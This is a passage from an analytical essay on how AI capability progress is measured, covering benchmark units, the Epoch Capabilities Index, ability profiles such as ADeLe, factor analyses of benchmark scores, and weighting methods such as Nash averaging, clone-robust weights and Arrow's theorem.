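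Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Many of the new benchmarks test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared at about the same time. The ECI may therefore have shifted towards what the newest models do best. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since the slopes would look the same if the new tests were better at telling strong models from weak ones and the ECI had correctly allowed for that.

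Lewis thinks we can compare the sizes of some gaps between AI systems as well as rank the systems. Most people would agree that the United States is much closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, although democracy has no unit. They could also agree that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was bigger than the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Such judgements fail when the gaps are similar, as they usually are when people argue about whether progress has sped up. Lewis recommends breaking broad questions into concrete ones, such as judging whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk by looking at incidents, insurance premiums and the number of newly found software flaws. For AI as a whole, Lewis considers economic figures the least bad summary, because a customer's willingness to pay for an upgrade at least shows what the upgrade is worth.

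### A bag of tasks has no natural unit

Vaintrob (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that the trouble comes from how people build benchmarks. A typical benchmark is a "grab-bag" of tasks, and its score is the share that a model completes. Whoever picks the tasks decides how many there are at each level of difficulty, which determines how far the score moves when a model improves.

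Suppose tasks come in ten levels of difficulty and a model solves everything up to its own level. One test has 10 tasks at each level, and another has 46 tasks at level 5 and 6 at each of the other levels. Moving from level 4 to level 5 adds 10 points on the first test and 46 on the second. A later move from level 8 to level 9 adds 10 points on the first and 6 on the second. The first test shows steady progress and the second shows a sharp slowdown, even though both rank the models in the same order.

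Vaintrob's main example is FrontierMath, which then had 300 problems in its main set. If a new model solves 60 more of them, it may have become much better at maths, or it may have learned one technique that 60 similar problems needed. The only way to find out is to look at the problems, which means using the benchmark as a collection of test cases instead of a measurement. It can also be unclear which of two models is better. One might solve about 40% of the main set and 20% of the hardest problems while another solves 60% and 5%, which was roughly the pattern for two versions of Gemini 3 in early 2026.

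Combining many benchmarks may not help. Twenty benchmarks that show the same trend might provide only about as much evidence as three independent ones, because they have so much in common. Test makers also have a reason to write tasks that separate the models already on the market, so a large pool will contain too many tasks at the difficulty levels where those models cluster.

Vaintrob is more relaxed about three kinds of measure:

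| Kind of measure | Examples | Remaining drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities that exist outside the test | Time horizons, how much faster people work with AI, agents' profits | Harder to estimate |
| Units that belong to an activity | Elo ratings, Brier scores (the average squared error of probability forecasts) | Further from what people care about |
| Unusually careful samples of tasks | GDPval | Equal steps in the score might still not deserve equal weight |

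Lewis would accept fewer of these, because a model with twice the time horizon isn't obviously twice as capable. Vaintrob's approach also doesn't solve the problem of weights. Profits are all measured in dollars, but an agent that runs a shop and one that trades shares will improve at different rates, so somebody has to decide which business to test.

### What readers replied

One commenter on Vaintrob's post asked whether distorted units matter for forecasting, since progress that has followed a straight line on an arbitrary scale may continue to do so. This is a good reply for forecasts of scores. A forecaster who expects the ECI to rise by 14 points next year can work out what that implies for each benchmark, and would get the same answers after relabelling the scale. But the line can't show that next year's gain will be as big as this year's in any other sense, and it may bend if people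 start to write different tests.

Another commenter proposed treating every benchmark as a match between each pair of models and calculating Elo ratings from the wins. The ratings would have a clear meaning, the odds that one model beats another on a benchmark from the list, but they would depend on which benchmarks are listed. Suppose model X beats model Y on six coding benchmarks and loses on three legal ones, so the odds are two to one in X's favor. If evaluators then split each legal benchmark into four and Y wins them all, Y has 12 wins to X's six and the odds become two to one in Y's favor, although neither model has changed.

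A third suggestion was to report the percentage of people a model beats at a task we care about. This is easy to understand, but we have to choose the people. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, skilled people from other fields scored 22%, slightly below random guessing, and specialists with doctorates scored 81%. A model that scored 50% would look superhuman next to the first group and weak next to the second. The percentage also can't rise any further once a model beats everyone.

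Replies to Lewis were mostly friendly. One reader wrote that almost everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis. This reader liked revenue as an alternative, but pointed out that if revenue trends continue, Anthropic will earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years. So even a measure with a perfect unit can give an absurd forecast. Another reader noted that temperature was once hard to define too, because the scales of different instruments matched only at the points where people had set them to match. Scientists made progress anyway by testing which measurements predicted the outcomes they needed.

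A LessWrong commenter asked whether any relevant measure was failing to improve. If none is, the exact shape of the curve doesn't matter for most purposes. Someone replied that AI writing had not improved, although measures of grammar and vocabulary had. By the argument from index theory, one such exception is enough for some users to disagree about whether AI has improved.

### A profile of abilities

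Critics of a single number can publish a separate score for each ability instead. ADeLe, short for Annotated-Demand-Levels, is the most detailed attempt. It has 18 scales, most of them for cognitive skills that psychologists already study, and its developers use it in three steps:

1. They define levels from 0 to 5 and above on each scale, with examples. On the scale for spatial and physical reasoning, copying text is level 0, predicting where a thrown ball will land in a light wind is level 3, and writing assembly instructions for a complex machine is level 5.
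2. They have a language model rate questions on every scale. The first version contains 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The developers checked some of the ratings against those of people and found that they agreed.
3. They give an AI model the questions and work out its ability on each scale. To do this, they take the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, and find the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

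A score of 4 on a knowledge scale means that the model correctly answers about half of the questions that require undergraduate knowledge, as long as they aren't harder in some other way. Unlike an ECI score, this score doesn't change when evaluators add other models.

According to the *ADELE technical blog*, evaluators can also use the scales to check whether a benchmark measures the abilities its designers intended. Many benchmarks do not. Some that are supposed to test reasoning also require a great deal of knowledge, and others make little use of skills they are supposed to cover. The profiles also matched or beat other methods at predicting whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, and they held up better on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, while models that write out long chains of reasoning did better on logic, learning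 and understanding other minds.

Other researchers used the scores of 21 models to follow progress over time. They combined the 18 scales into ten groups and found that the best scores had risen in all of them, though by different amounts, and in nearly straight lines except for attention and search. In 2023 and 2024, models overtook good 13- and 14-year-old students in every group where a comparison was possible. The data cover only text questions answered without tools and leave out Claude. They also contain no question above level 5, so the estimates for the strongest models are less reliable.

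The method also obscures uneven abilities. A model that scores 6 in mathematics and 1 in natural science will probably fail a question that requires level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in science, because its science is too weak. But the method counts the failure against the model's mathematics score, not its science score, because the question requires a higher level of mathematics than of science.

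A profile lets a law office look up the abilities it needs and ignore the rest, but each scale still has the problem of units. The steps from primary-school to middle-school knowledge and from undergraduate to graduate knowledge are both one level, and nothing guarantees that they are equal. The exception is the scale for the amount of work in a task, where each level above the lowest is a 10-fold increase in the time a competent person needs.

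The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a coarser profile for policymakers. Its 2025 AI Capability Indicators cover nine abilities, including language, problem solving, vision and handling objects. Each has five levels, and level 5 describes AI that matches the full range of human ability. The OECD's experts placed the systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Broad levels make it harder to read too much into a small gain, but a single level can also hide a year or more of progress.

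### A range of gains

A profile of gains on each task may be too long for someone who needs to know roughly how much AI has improved. An analyst can instead report the smallest and largest overall gains under any weights that people might reasonably defend. If all weights are allowed, the range runs from the smallest task gain to the largest, as in index theory, and is often too wide to be useful. Limiting the weights narrows the range.

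Suppose coding becomes 10 times cheaper, translation 3 times and legal answers 1.25 times. If the overall gain is a weighted geometric mean, it can be anywhere from 1.25-fold to 10-fold, depending on the weights. If everyone agrees that each task should get at least 20% of the weight, the range narrows to between 2.3-fold, with the spare 40% given to legal answers, and 5.2-fold, with it given to coding. If each task must get at least 30%, the range is 3.0-fold to 3.7-fold, and most people could ignore the remaining disagreement.

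The limits are judgements about which tasks matter, but they are milder than exact weights and readers can see them. They need to apply to whole fields, because splitting coding into two entries would otherwise double its guaranteed share.

Ranges also work for claims about speed. In the earlier example of systems A, B and C, progress slowed down if coding had more than about 42% of the weight and sped up if it had less. People whose weights for coding range from 10% to 40% can therefore agree that progress sped up, even though they disagree about every individual figure. If one of them prefers 60%, they can report only that the answer depends on the weights.

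### How many abilities the scores reveal

How much a single number hides depends on how many separate abilities AI models have. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* addresses this with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains, and so on.

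Epoch AI's analysis covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variation. All its weights were positive and fairly similar, so a model scores high on it by doing well across the benchmarks. Epoch AI compared the other components with those in random data of the same size. Only the second may have been larger than chance would produce, and the difference was slight.

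A model scores high on the second component if it does well on tasks where an agent uses a computer or plays the game Factorio, but poorly on the hardest maths and on tasks with video and images. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI. This fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents, so the component probably reflects what developers chose to work on.

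The other half of the variation may include real differences in skill as well as noise. A component appears only if scores on several benchmarks rise and fall together, so a skill that only one benchmark tests would look the same as random error. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores from similar results elsewhere in the data, which may have made the models look more alike than they are.

Results from a larger but narrower data set are less tidy. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzes 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multiple-choice puzzles on topics such as logic, sarcasm and the order of shuffled objects. The correlation between pairs of tasks averaged 0.64 but ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. After Kearns allowed for the models' size, measured by the number of adjustable values in their networks, the average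 fell to 0.48.

Kearns then used factor analysis, which infers hidden abilities from the variation that tasks share, leaving out what is specific to each task. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and it rose with model size. Kearns concluded that this apparent general ability is a stand-in for size. A version that included size and used S-shaped curves instead of straight lines produced three main factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first covers simple counting and parsing, the second reasoning and common sense, and the third keeping track of many steps.

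However, the evidence for blaming size is weak. Kearns got almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) after changing the curves but leaving size out, so changing the curves was enough to break up the general factor. This supports Lewis's concern, because the number of abilities we find then depends on an assumption about how scores relate to ability. Even if the general factor does follow size, that may be because larger models have more general ability.

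| Analysis | Share of the largest component | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, varied benchmarks | About 50% of all variation | One borderline component, others no larger than chance |
| Kearns, principal components of the puzzles | At least 73% of all variation | Several small components |
| Kearns, factors from raw scores | 72% of shared variation | 16% in one factor, 12% in three others |
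| Kearns, factors with S-shaped curves and size | 41% of shared variation | 36%, 14%, and 9% in two others |

The largest component is bigger for the puzzles than for Epoch AI's benchmarks, at least partly because the puzzles resemble one another. Adding coding agents and video to a set of tests gives models more ways to differ.

Adding people gives still more. Average people score 77% on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles, and most can't do GPQA's science questions, while many AI models have the opposite pattern. No single scale can reproduce both orders. In August 2026 the researchers who had followed the ADeLe scores over time therefore built a version of the ECI with four abilities and included nine levels of human performers, from average people to committees of experts. Its formula is:

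expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)))

Here θ₁ to θ₄ are a test-taker's four abilities, a₁ to a₄ show how much the benchmark draws on each, d is its difficulty, and g is the score from guessing. A strong ability can make up for a weak one.

The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-takers and benchmarks, and at first their calculations did not settle on one set of abilities. They had to assume that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. The four resulting abilities were abstract puzzle solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and performance on older question-answering tests.

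| Ability | Best AI models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Probably above every human level, including expert committees |
| Work as an agent | About level with skilled generalists |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Older question answering | Unknown, since nobody has run these tests on recent models |

A general statement that AI has or hasn't reached the human level would hide these differences. The table is uncertain, though, because it follows six of the ten runs of the calculation, and the other four placed the human groups differently. In those four, the best models were still below the average person on abstract puzzles.

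The four-ability version predicted held-out scores far better than a one-ability version did, by about 1,000 points on a logarithmic measure of accuracy (standard error 33). But both versions covered people as well as AI models, and the strengths of the two groups differ so much that a single scale was bound to do poorly. The comparison is therefore good evidence that people and AI models don't fit on one scale, but much weaker evidence that AI models differ from one another in four ways.

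### What one dominant component leaves open

A dominant component means that past models can mostly be put in one order, but it doesn't mean that they gained equally on every task. Suppose that each year the cost of a coding task falls 10-fold and that of a legal answer falls 1.25-fold:

| | First system | Second system | Third system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding task | $1 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Legal answer | $1 | $0.80 | $0.64 |

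The logarithms of the two costs are perfectly correlated, so one component explains all of the variation. Yet over the two years a software firm gains 100-fold, while a law office that buys no code gains less than 1.6-fold. No component analysis can remove that difference, because correlation does not depend on the size of the changes.

The component also describes only the models in the data. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies rise together because both increase with age. AI scores may rise together for a similar reason, as developers spend more and work on many skills at once. Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, where one underlying ability drives all the scores, from a "contingent" one, where developers must improve each skill separately and do so because customers want them all. Scores would look much the same in both worlds until a developer stopped working on one of the skills.

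Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not bring exceptional results in advanced maths. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data for particular industries is probably stronger evidence. In a contingent world, AI can still improve at everything as long as developers keep paying for it, but a forecaster can't assume that a skill nobody works on will improve as fast as the others.

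Kearns tested how well past patterns carry over to stronger models by fitting three methods to the weakest 80% of the scores on each puzzle task and predicting the top 20%. All three were less accurate for the best models, which are the ones forecasters care about. The average squared error rose from 0.86 to 1.16 with several factors, from 0.91 to 1.47 with principal components, and from 1.70 to 3.56 with size alone. The differences between the first two methods could easily be due to chance.

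A better test would be to check whether scores still follow the general component on a benchmark for an unusual skill that no developer has trained for. But Epoch AI points out that outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model. It adds that benchmarks on which the best models do badly attract the most attention, so the best-known tests may exaggerate how uneven the models are.

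## Whether the choice of tests brings society's priorities back in

An index that uses no demand data still needs a list of tests, and the list affects the weights. In the equal-weight example, splitting coding into several entries changed the weights. Critics of weakly independent indices therefore argue that somebody's view of what matters shapes the index before the calculation starts.

Priorities can enter when researchers decide which benchmarks to write, when evaluators decide how many tests to include from each field, and when developers decide which tasks to train for. The first two decisions change how much weight each task gets. The third changes how much AI improves at each task, so reweighting the tasks cannot remove its effect.

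### Which benchmarks get written

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents with the US labour market. They used a language model to match the benchmarks' tasks to occupations, and two people who checked a sample agreed with about 90% of its choices. Most tasks belonged to computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 7.6% of US workers. Other fields do much of their work on computers too, but have few tests:

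| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

If the tasks followed demand, management would have far more of them, because it is one of the highest-paid fields. Wang and colleagues think convenience explains the pattern better. Researchers prefer tasks they can describe briefly and mark automatically, and programming suits this because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Programming also helps with work in other fields, which justifies some of the emphasis, but general programming tests miss much of what those fields involve.

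The choice of tests does bring in priorities, but mostly those of the people who write benchmarks. An index built from these tests would be independent of the public's priorities in the sense that it would largely not reflect them.

### How many tests cover each field

The ECI's pool has grown from nearly 40 benchmarks at its launch to 59. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists them by source and not by subject. Sorting them by subject gives roughly these numbers:

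| Field | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Older question-answering tests | 12 |
| Software and machine learning | 10 |
| Maths | 8 |
| Office work and computer use | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 |
| Science, games, puzzles, writing and others | 21 |

Software, machine learning and maths make up about 30% of the pool. No benchmark seems to be devoted to law or medicine, although broader ones such as GDPval include some of both. These counts are only a rough guide to each field's influence on the ECI, because a benchmark's weight also depends on its slope. FrontierMath has four entries, for two versions of each of two problem sets. When a model has scores on both versions of a set, Epoch AI uses only the newer score to limit double counting.

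Epoch AI says it aims for benchmarks that are "diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated, and widely used". The ECI's formula uses no demand data, but economic value is one of the criteria for choosing the benchmarks. So the ECI is weakly independent only if we take the list of tests as given.

According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general pool contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so the institute had to add 34 to build a separate cybersecurity score. A large jump in hacking ability could therefore have little effect on the general ECI. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for maths and software engineering, but these can't show whether models have improved faster at one than the other, because Epoch AI scales both scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

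The best reply is that the mix of fields hardly affects the ranking. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 benchmarks and finds a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different ones. If a model's maths score predicts its coding score nearly as well as another coding test would, replacing some maths tests with coding tests should change few rankings. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart raises such correlations. The comparison also leaves out fields that have no tests. Ho and colleagues left out benchmarks at random, which also can't show the effect of a field that was never in the pool.

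### Which tasks developers train for

Even a perfectly balanced set of tests would show the fastest progress in the fields where developers work hardest. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may concentrate limited resources on a few central fields such as coding and neglect many other economically valuable ones. They may also train for high benchmark scores without improving the underlying abilities ("benchmaxxing"), and Epoch AI sees some evidence that they do this more than other developers.

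If a company trains its models mainly for coding because customers pay for it, the models do get better at coding, and a good measure should show that. But the measured gains across different tasks will then partly reflect customer demand, even if the evaluator never looks at spending.

The effect is larger when the test pool favours the same field as the developers. Suppose an index is an equal-weight geometric mean of four coding tests and one legal test. Developers can make answers in either field 10 times cheaper, while answers in the other become only 1.25 times cheaper. The index rises 6.6-fold if they choose coding and 1.9-fold if they choose law. The technical achievement may be equally great in both cases, but the index shows more than three times as much progress in the first.

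We have less evidence about this route than about the others, because companies don't publish what they train on.

### Letting the scores set the weights

Some researchers try to remove the evaluator's judgement by calculating each test's weight from the scores. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which is designed to give the same result however many copies of a test are included.

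The method treats evaluation as a game between two imaginary players. One picks models and wants a high score, and the other picks tests and wants a low one. Each may choose a mixture of models or tests rather than a single one. In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only their own mixture. The test player's equilibrium mixture gives the weight of each test.

Suppose three models have these scores:

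| | Coding test | Legal test | Simple average | Simple average with the coding test listed twice | Nash average in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 90% | 30% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Model Y | 50% | 70% | 60% | 57% | 60% |
| Model Z | 40% | 60% | 50% | 47% | 50% |

The weights come from these steps:

1. If the test player always picks coding, the other player picks X and gets 90%. If the test player always picks law, the other player picks Y and gets 70%.
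2. If the test player picks each test half the time, X and Y both average 60% and Z averages 50%. No other mixture of tests holds the best model to a lower score, so each test gets a weight of 50%.
3. Now list the coding test twice. The test player still wants to pick coding half the time, and it makes no difference which copy they pick. Many equilibria are possible, so Nash averaging uses the one with the most even weights. Each copy gets 25% and the legal test keeps its 50%.

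With simple averages, copying the coding test put X 13 points ahead of Y. With Nash averaging, copying it changed nothing. In their example, Balduzzi and colleagues copied a model instead of a test. They started with three models that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and each had a weight of a third. After they copied one model, the original and the copy each had a weight of a sixth.

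Balduzzi and colleagues also tried the method on 20 players of 54 Atari video games, most of them AI systems. Human players tied for first place, although AI systems had done better than people on average. They concluded that too many of the games suited the AI systems of the time.

The calculation doesn't require an opinion about which tests matter, but its weights don't match any particular user's needs. A tie at 60% is therefore of little use to a software firm or a law office. A software firm that gives coding 90% of the weight would score X at 84% and Y at 52%, while a law office that gives coding 10% would score X at 36% and Y at 68%.

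The test player also looks for the hardest mixture, which can have odd results. Suppose an evaluator adds a medical test on which all three models score 20%. The test player would always pick medicine, and the three models would tie, although X is still much better than Y at coding. Rescaling the scores on each test, as Balduzzi and colleagues did for the Atari games, can change this result, but then somebody has to choose the scale. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes the related criticism that the final score may rest on only a few tasks even when many are available, and that users cannot give important tasks more weight.

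Balduzzi and colleagues accept that Nash averaging takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to disagree with the weights. They also note that the weights depend on which models are compared. This is a serious drawback for measuring progress, because adding a new model can change the weights and therefore the measured gap between two older models. The method also can't correct for tests that were never written.

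### Letting similarity set the weights

Exact copies are rare, and evaluators more often have tests that are nearly the same, such as two sets of software bugs from similar projects. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) designed weights for this case in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*. Their method represents each test as a point, with similar tests close together, and makes close neighbours share their weight.

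The sharing works like a local vote. The evaluator chooses a radius, and every point in the space that lies within that distance of at least one test has one vote. It divides its vote equally among all the tests within the radius. Suppose two coding tests are at 0 and 0.2 on a line and a legal test is at 5. The weights depend on the radius:

| Radius | Weight of both coding tests together | Weight of the legal test |
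|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% |

With a radius of 0.1, no point is within reach of both coding tests, so they count as unrelated and each of the three tests gets a third of the weight. With a radius of 1, most of the coding tests' voters overlap, so the two together get little more weight than one test would. With a radius of 10, the legal test also shares many of its voters with the coding tests and loses part of its weight.

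Berriaud and Wattenhofer also leave the evaluator to decide how to measure the distance between tests. A test of contract law is close to a test of employment law in subject, but it may be closer to a test of reading long technical manuals in the skills it needs. The evaluator's choice determines which tests count as versions of the same thing, and so how much weight a field can gain by having many tests.

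Berriaud and Wattenhofer proved that no rule for weighting tests can meet three basic requirements that seem reasonable: a group of near-copies keeps the same total weight as the original, tests in symmetrical positions have equal weights, and two very similar tests have similar weights. They relaxed the first. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) extends the approach to other kinds of distance. It also proves that, in networks that link similar tests, any rule robust to copies will sometimes raise one test's weight when an evaluator adds a different test.

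Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, dealt with another practical problem, that most scores are missing. They collected developers' published results for 354 model versions on 148 benchmarks, and had only about 10% of the possible scores. They fitted a curve for each benchmark, much as the ECI does, and gave less weight to benchmarks whose written descriptions resembled those of many others.

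To test the new weights, they added four copies of a benchmark and measured how far models moved in the ranking. Models moved an average of 1.95 places with equal weights and 0.63 with the new weights. But when only a quarter of the models with scores on the original also had scores on the copies, the average move was slightly larger with the new weights (0.76 places) than with equal weights (0.68).

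Adding four copies of a benchmark can change models' rankings because the original and each copy get a fifth of the benchmark's weight. A model with only the original score therefore gets a fifth of the weight that a model with all five scores gets. Lin and Lin reduced the average change to 0.15 places by calculating separate weights for each model from the benchmarks it had taken.

The new weights made the ranking more stable, but they predicted results on other benchmarks no better than equal weights did, so the scores alone gave Lin and Lin little reason to prefer one set of weights to another. They also hadn't checked whether benchmarks with similar descriptions measure the same ability. The method reduces the effect of near-identical benchmarks but not of broad imbalances, so ten quite different coding benchmarks would still far outweigh one legal benchmark.

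### Combining rankings

An evaluator can avoid comparing points on different tests by using only each test's ranking of the models. Each test then acts like a voter, and the evaluator needs a rule for combining the votes. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that Nash averaging is a rediscovery of maximal lotteries, a method from voting theory.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings can have all the properties that we would like. Applied to AI, the theorem covers any comparison of at least three models on at least two tests. No rule can meet all of these conditions:

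- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always puts the models in a consistent order.
- If every test ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two.
- No single test decides the result regardless of the others.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show how this affects real evaluations. They used data from HELM, a project that measures language models in several ways, and counted each measure as a voter. On questions about formal logic, three older models came out in this order:

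| | Accuracy | Speed | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Second | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Worst | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote has no winner. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of 57 subjects when they searched through combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures.

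Averaging each model's ranks avoids circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But it breaks the condition that the order of two models should depend only on how those two performed. On a set of world history questions, adding Llama 2 to the comparison moved Claude 3 Opus from above GPT-3.5 to below it, although neither of those two models' results had changed. Gordienko and colleagues found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

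Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every combination of rankings, so an evaluator can escape it if the actual rankings follow a pattern. Gordienko and colleagues studied three patterns that guarantee a consistent result from majority voting, the first two only with an odd number of voters:

1. *Single-peaked* rankings. We can place the models along a line, for example from small to large, so that each measure has a favourite point and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side.
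2. *Group-separable* rankings. In any set of models, all the measures agree on a way to split it into two groups, with one group entirely above the other on each measure. The measures may disagree about which group is better.
3. Near-agreement. Any two measures disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

They tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures. In 47% of them, at least one of the three patterns held for all 57 subjects. Rankings were single-peaked in 99% of the combinations where all the measures were versions of accuracy, but in only 33% of those that included speed or length. Any one of the patterns guarantees that majority voting gives a consistent order, but voting can also give one without them, and it did give one in 94% of all the individual cases. In a separate collection of 80 machine-learning data sets, it did so for only 40.

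This gives limited support to the idea of one general ability. The most consistent results came from nearly identical measures, and adding a measure of something else, such as speed, often made the results inconsistent. So a consistent ranking may only mean that the evaluator chose similar tests.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly to the ECI or to an average score, because both use the size of the differences between models as well as their order. They avoid the problem by assuming how many points on one test are worth a point on another, which means they assign weights to the tasks.

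### Weighting questions by welfare

In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) make society's priorities part of the formula instead of trying to keep them out. They reason that because developers respond to benchmarks, publishing a score influences what companies work on. The weights should therefore lead companies towards improvements that benefit society.

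In their model, the evaluator announces a weight for each question and a company then decides how much effort to spend. For a single question, the best weight is:

weight = w × x / (x + r × s)

Here w is the value to society of a better result, x is how easily effort improves it, s is the noise, or how much results vary by chance between training runs, and r is how much the company dislikes that uncertainty. If w, x and r are all 1, a question with a noise level of 0.25 gets a weight of 0.8, and one with a noise level of 1 gets 0.5. The noisier question gets less weight because the company runs a bigger risk of spending money and seeing no gain. Without noise, the weight would equal the value to society.

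Haupt and colleagues applied these criteria to OLMES, the set of fairly easy benchmarks that Patel and Han also used. For social value they took a survey of 1,500 US workers, who said which tasks they would like AI to do for them and where they wanted to stay involved. A language model matched each question to the kinds of work it resembles. They found that:

- Few questions matched what workers want. Only 6% of the matches, weighted by their importance to each question, were to activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as a helper. Between 27% and 29% were to activities where workers wanted little or no AI.
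- Maths questions did poorly. In a sample of 317 questions, each of the 52 maths questions had a rival among the general-knowledge questions that was at least as good on both of the workers' criteria and better on one.
- Training on worked examples was the cheapest way to improve half of the questions. Reinforcement learning was cheapest for about a third and more pretraining for 14%. An equal-weight average would therefore push companies towards whatever improves easily with worked examples.
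- Some benchmarks were much noisier than others. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending to a passage, had about three times as much unexplained variation as MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

The result for maths depends heavily on whose welfare counts. Haupt and colleagues say their survey leaves out consumers, students, scientists and safety, among others. A panel of physicists would probably value maths more. *JobBench* (2026) makes a similar choice about whose interests count by testing agents on the work that experts most want to delegate. It contrasts this with GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which select tasks mainly for their economic value.

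The study measured costs on models with 4 billion adjustable values and noise on models with 410 million, both far smaller than current leading models. It also ranked questions on each criterion separately and didn't calculate final weights. The formula is better suited to steering progress than to measuring it, because it gives two questions with the same social value different weights if one is easier to improve on. That makes sense as an incentive but would distort a record of how far AI has come.

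### When the test set changes

Evaluators also have to replace tests that have become too easy. Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores. The blogger datamager points out that the index's top score was 69 in August 2025 and only 61 about a year later, although the best models had improved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. The score fell because the company had added harder tests. One update lowered the top score from 73 to 50, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*.

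These updates also change what the index measures. The Decoder listed four equally weighted categories in version 4.0: agents, programming, scientific reasoning and general ability. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) moved more weight to tasks for agents. In September it dropped the science test GPQA Diamond, which models had saturated, added two tests of office work and gave more weight to tests whose questions are private. For version 5, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the categories as knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Scores can move even if the models and the weights stay the same. In August, Artificial Analysis reported gains of up to 2.7 points from changes to the tests and their marking.

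Chain-linking removes the sudden drop. Suppose one model scores 73 on the old tests and 50 on the new ones, and a later model scores 61 on the new tests. The later model scores 1.22 times as high, so its linked score is 73 × 1.22 = 89. An evaluator could instead add the 11-point difference, which gives 84. The series rises either way, but the size of the rise depends on the method.

Linked scores can also drift away from what any fixed set of tests would show. Suppose an evaluator uses a coding test to compare systems A and B, retires it because it is nearly saturated, and uses a legal test to compare B and C:

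| | System A | System B | System C | Gain from A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding test | 25% | 75% | 90% | 3.6-fold |
| Legal test | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3-fold |

The coding score triples from A to B and the legal score triples from B to C, so the linked index rises 9-fold. No customer gains that much, because neither score rises more than 3.6-fold from A to C. If the evaluator had used the legal test first and the coding test second, the index would have risen only 1.2-fold, which is less than any customer's gain.

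In practice, the linked series is more likely to overstate progress than to understate it. Evaluators tend to retire a test when its scores stop rising and replace it with one that has plenty of room for improvement. The series then includes each test's period of rapid growth and leaves out the slow periods before and after.

A scale based on one general ability, such as the ECI, avoids this problem if every test measures the same ability. Epoch AI refits old scores as new results arrive, whereas datamager built a similar index from Artificial Analysis's data but froze the scores of older models and used them to estimate the difficulty of each new test. Adding tests therefore never changes a published score, but any error in an old score affects the estimated difficulty of later tests and, through them, the scores of later models.

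*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) counts new tests as part of progress. Its index covers 8,858 combinations of a task and a data set, and rises both when a record improves and when researchers introduce a new combination. It gives more weight to benchmarks for which researchers have contributed more results. The index can continue indefinitely, but it also rises when researchers become interested in more tasks, so it partly measures their attention.

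An evaluator who links tests can check for drift by occasionally running a retired test on the newest models. In the example, testing C on coding would have shown that the gain was only 3.6-fold, not 9-fold. The check works only while the newest models still score below the old test's maximum.

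## Whether different measures agree on how fast AI is improving

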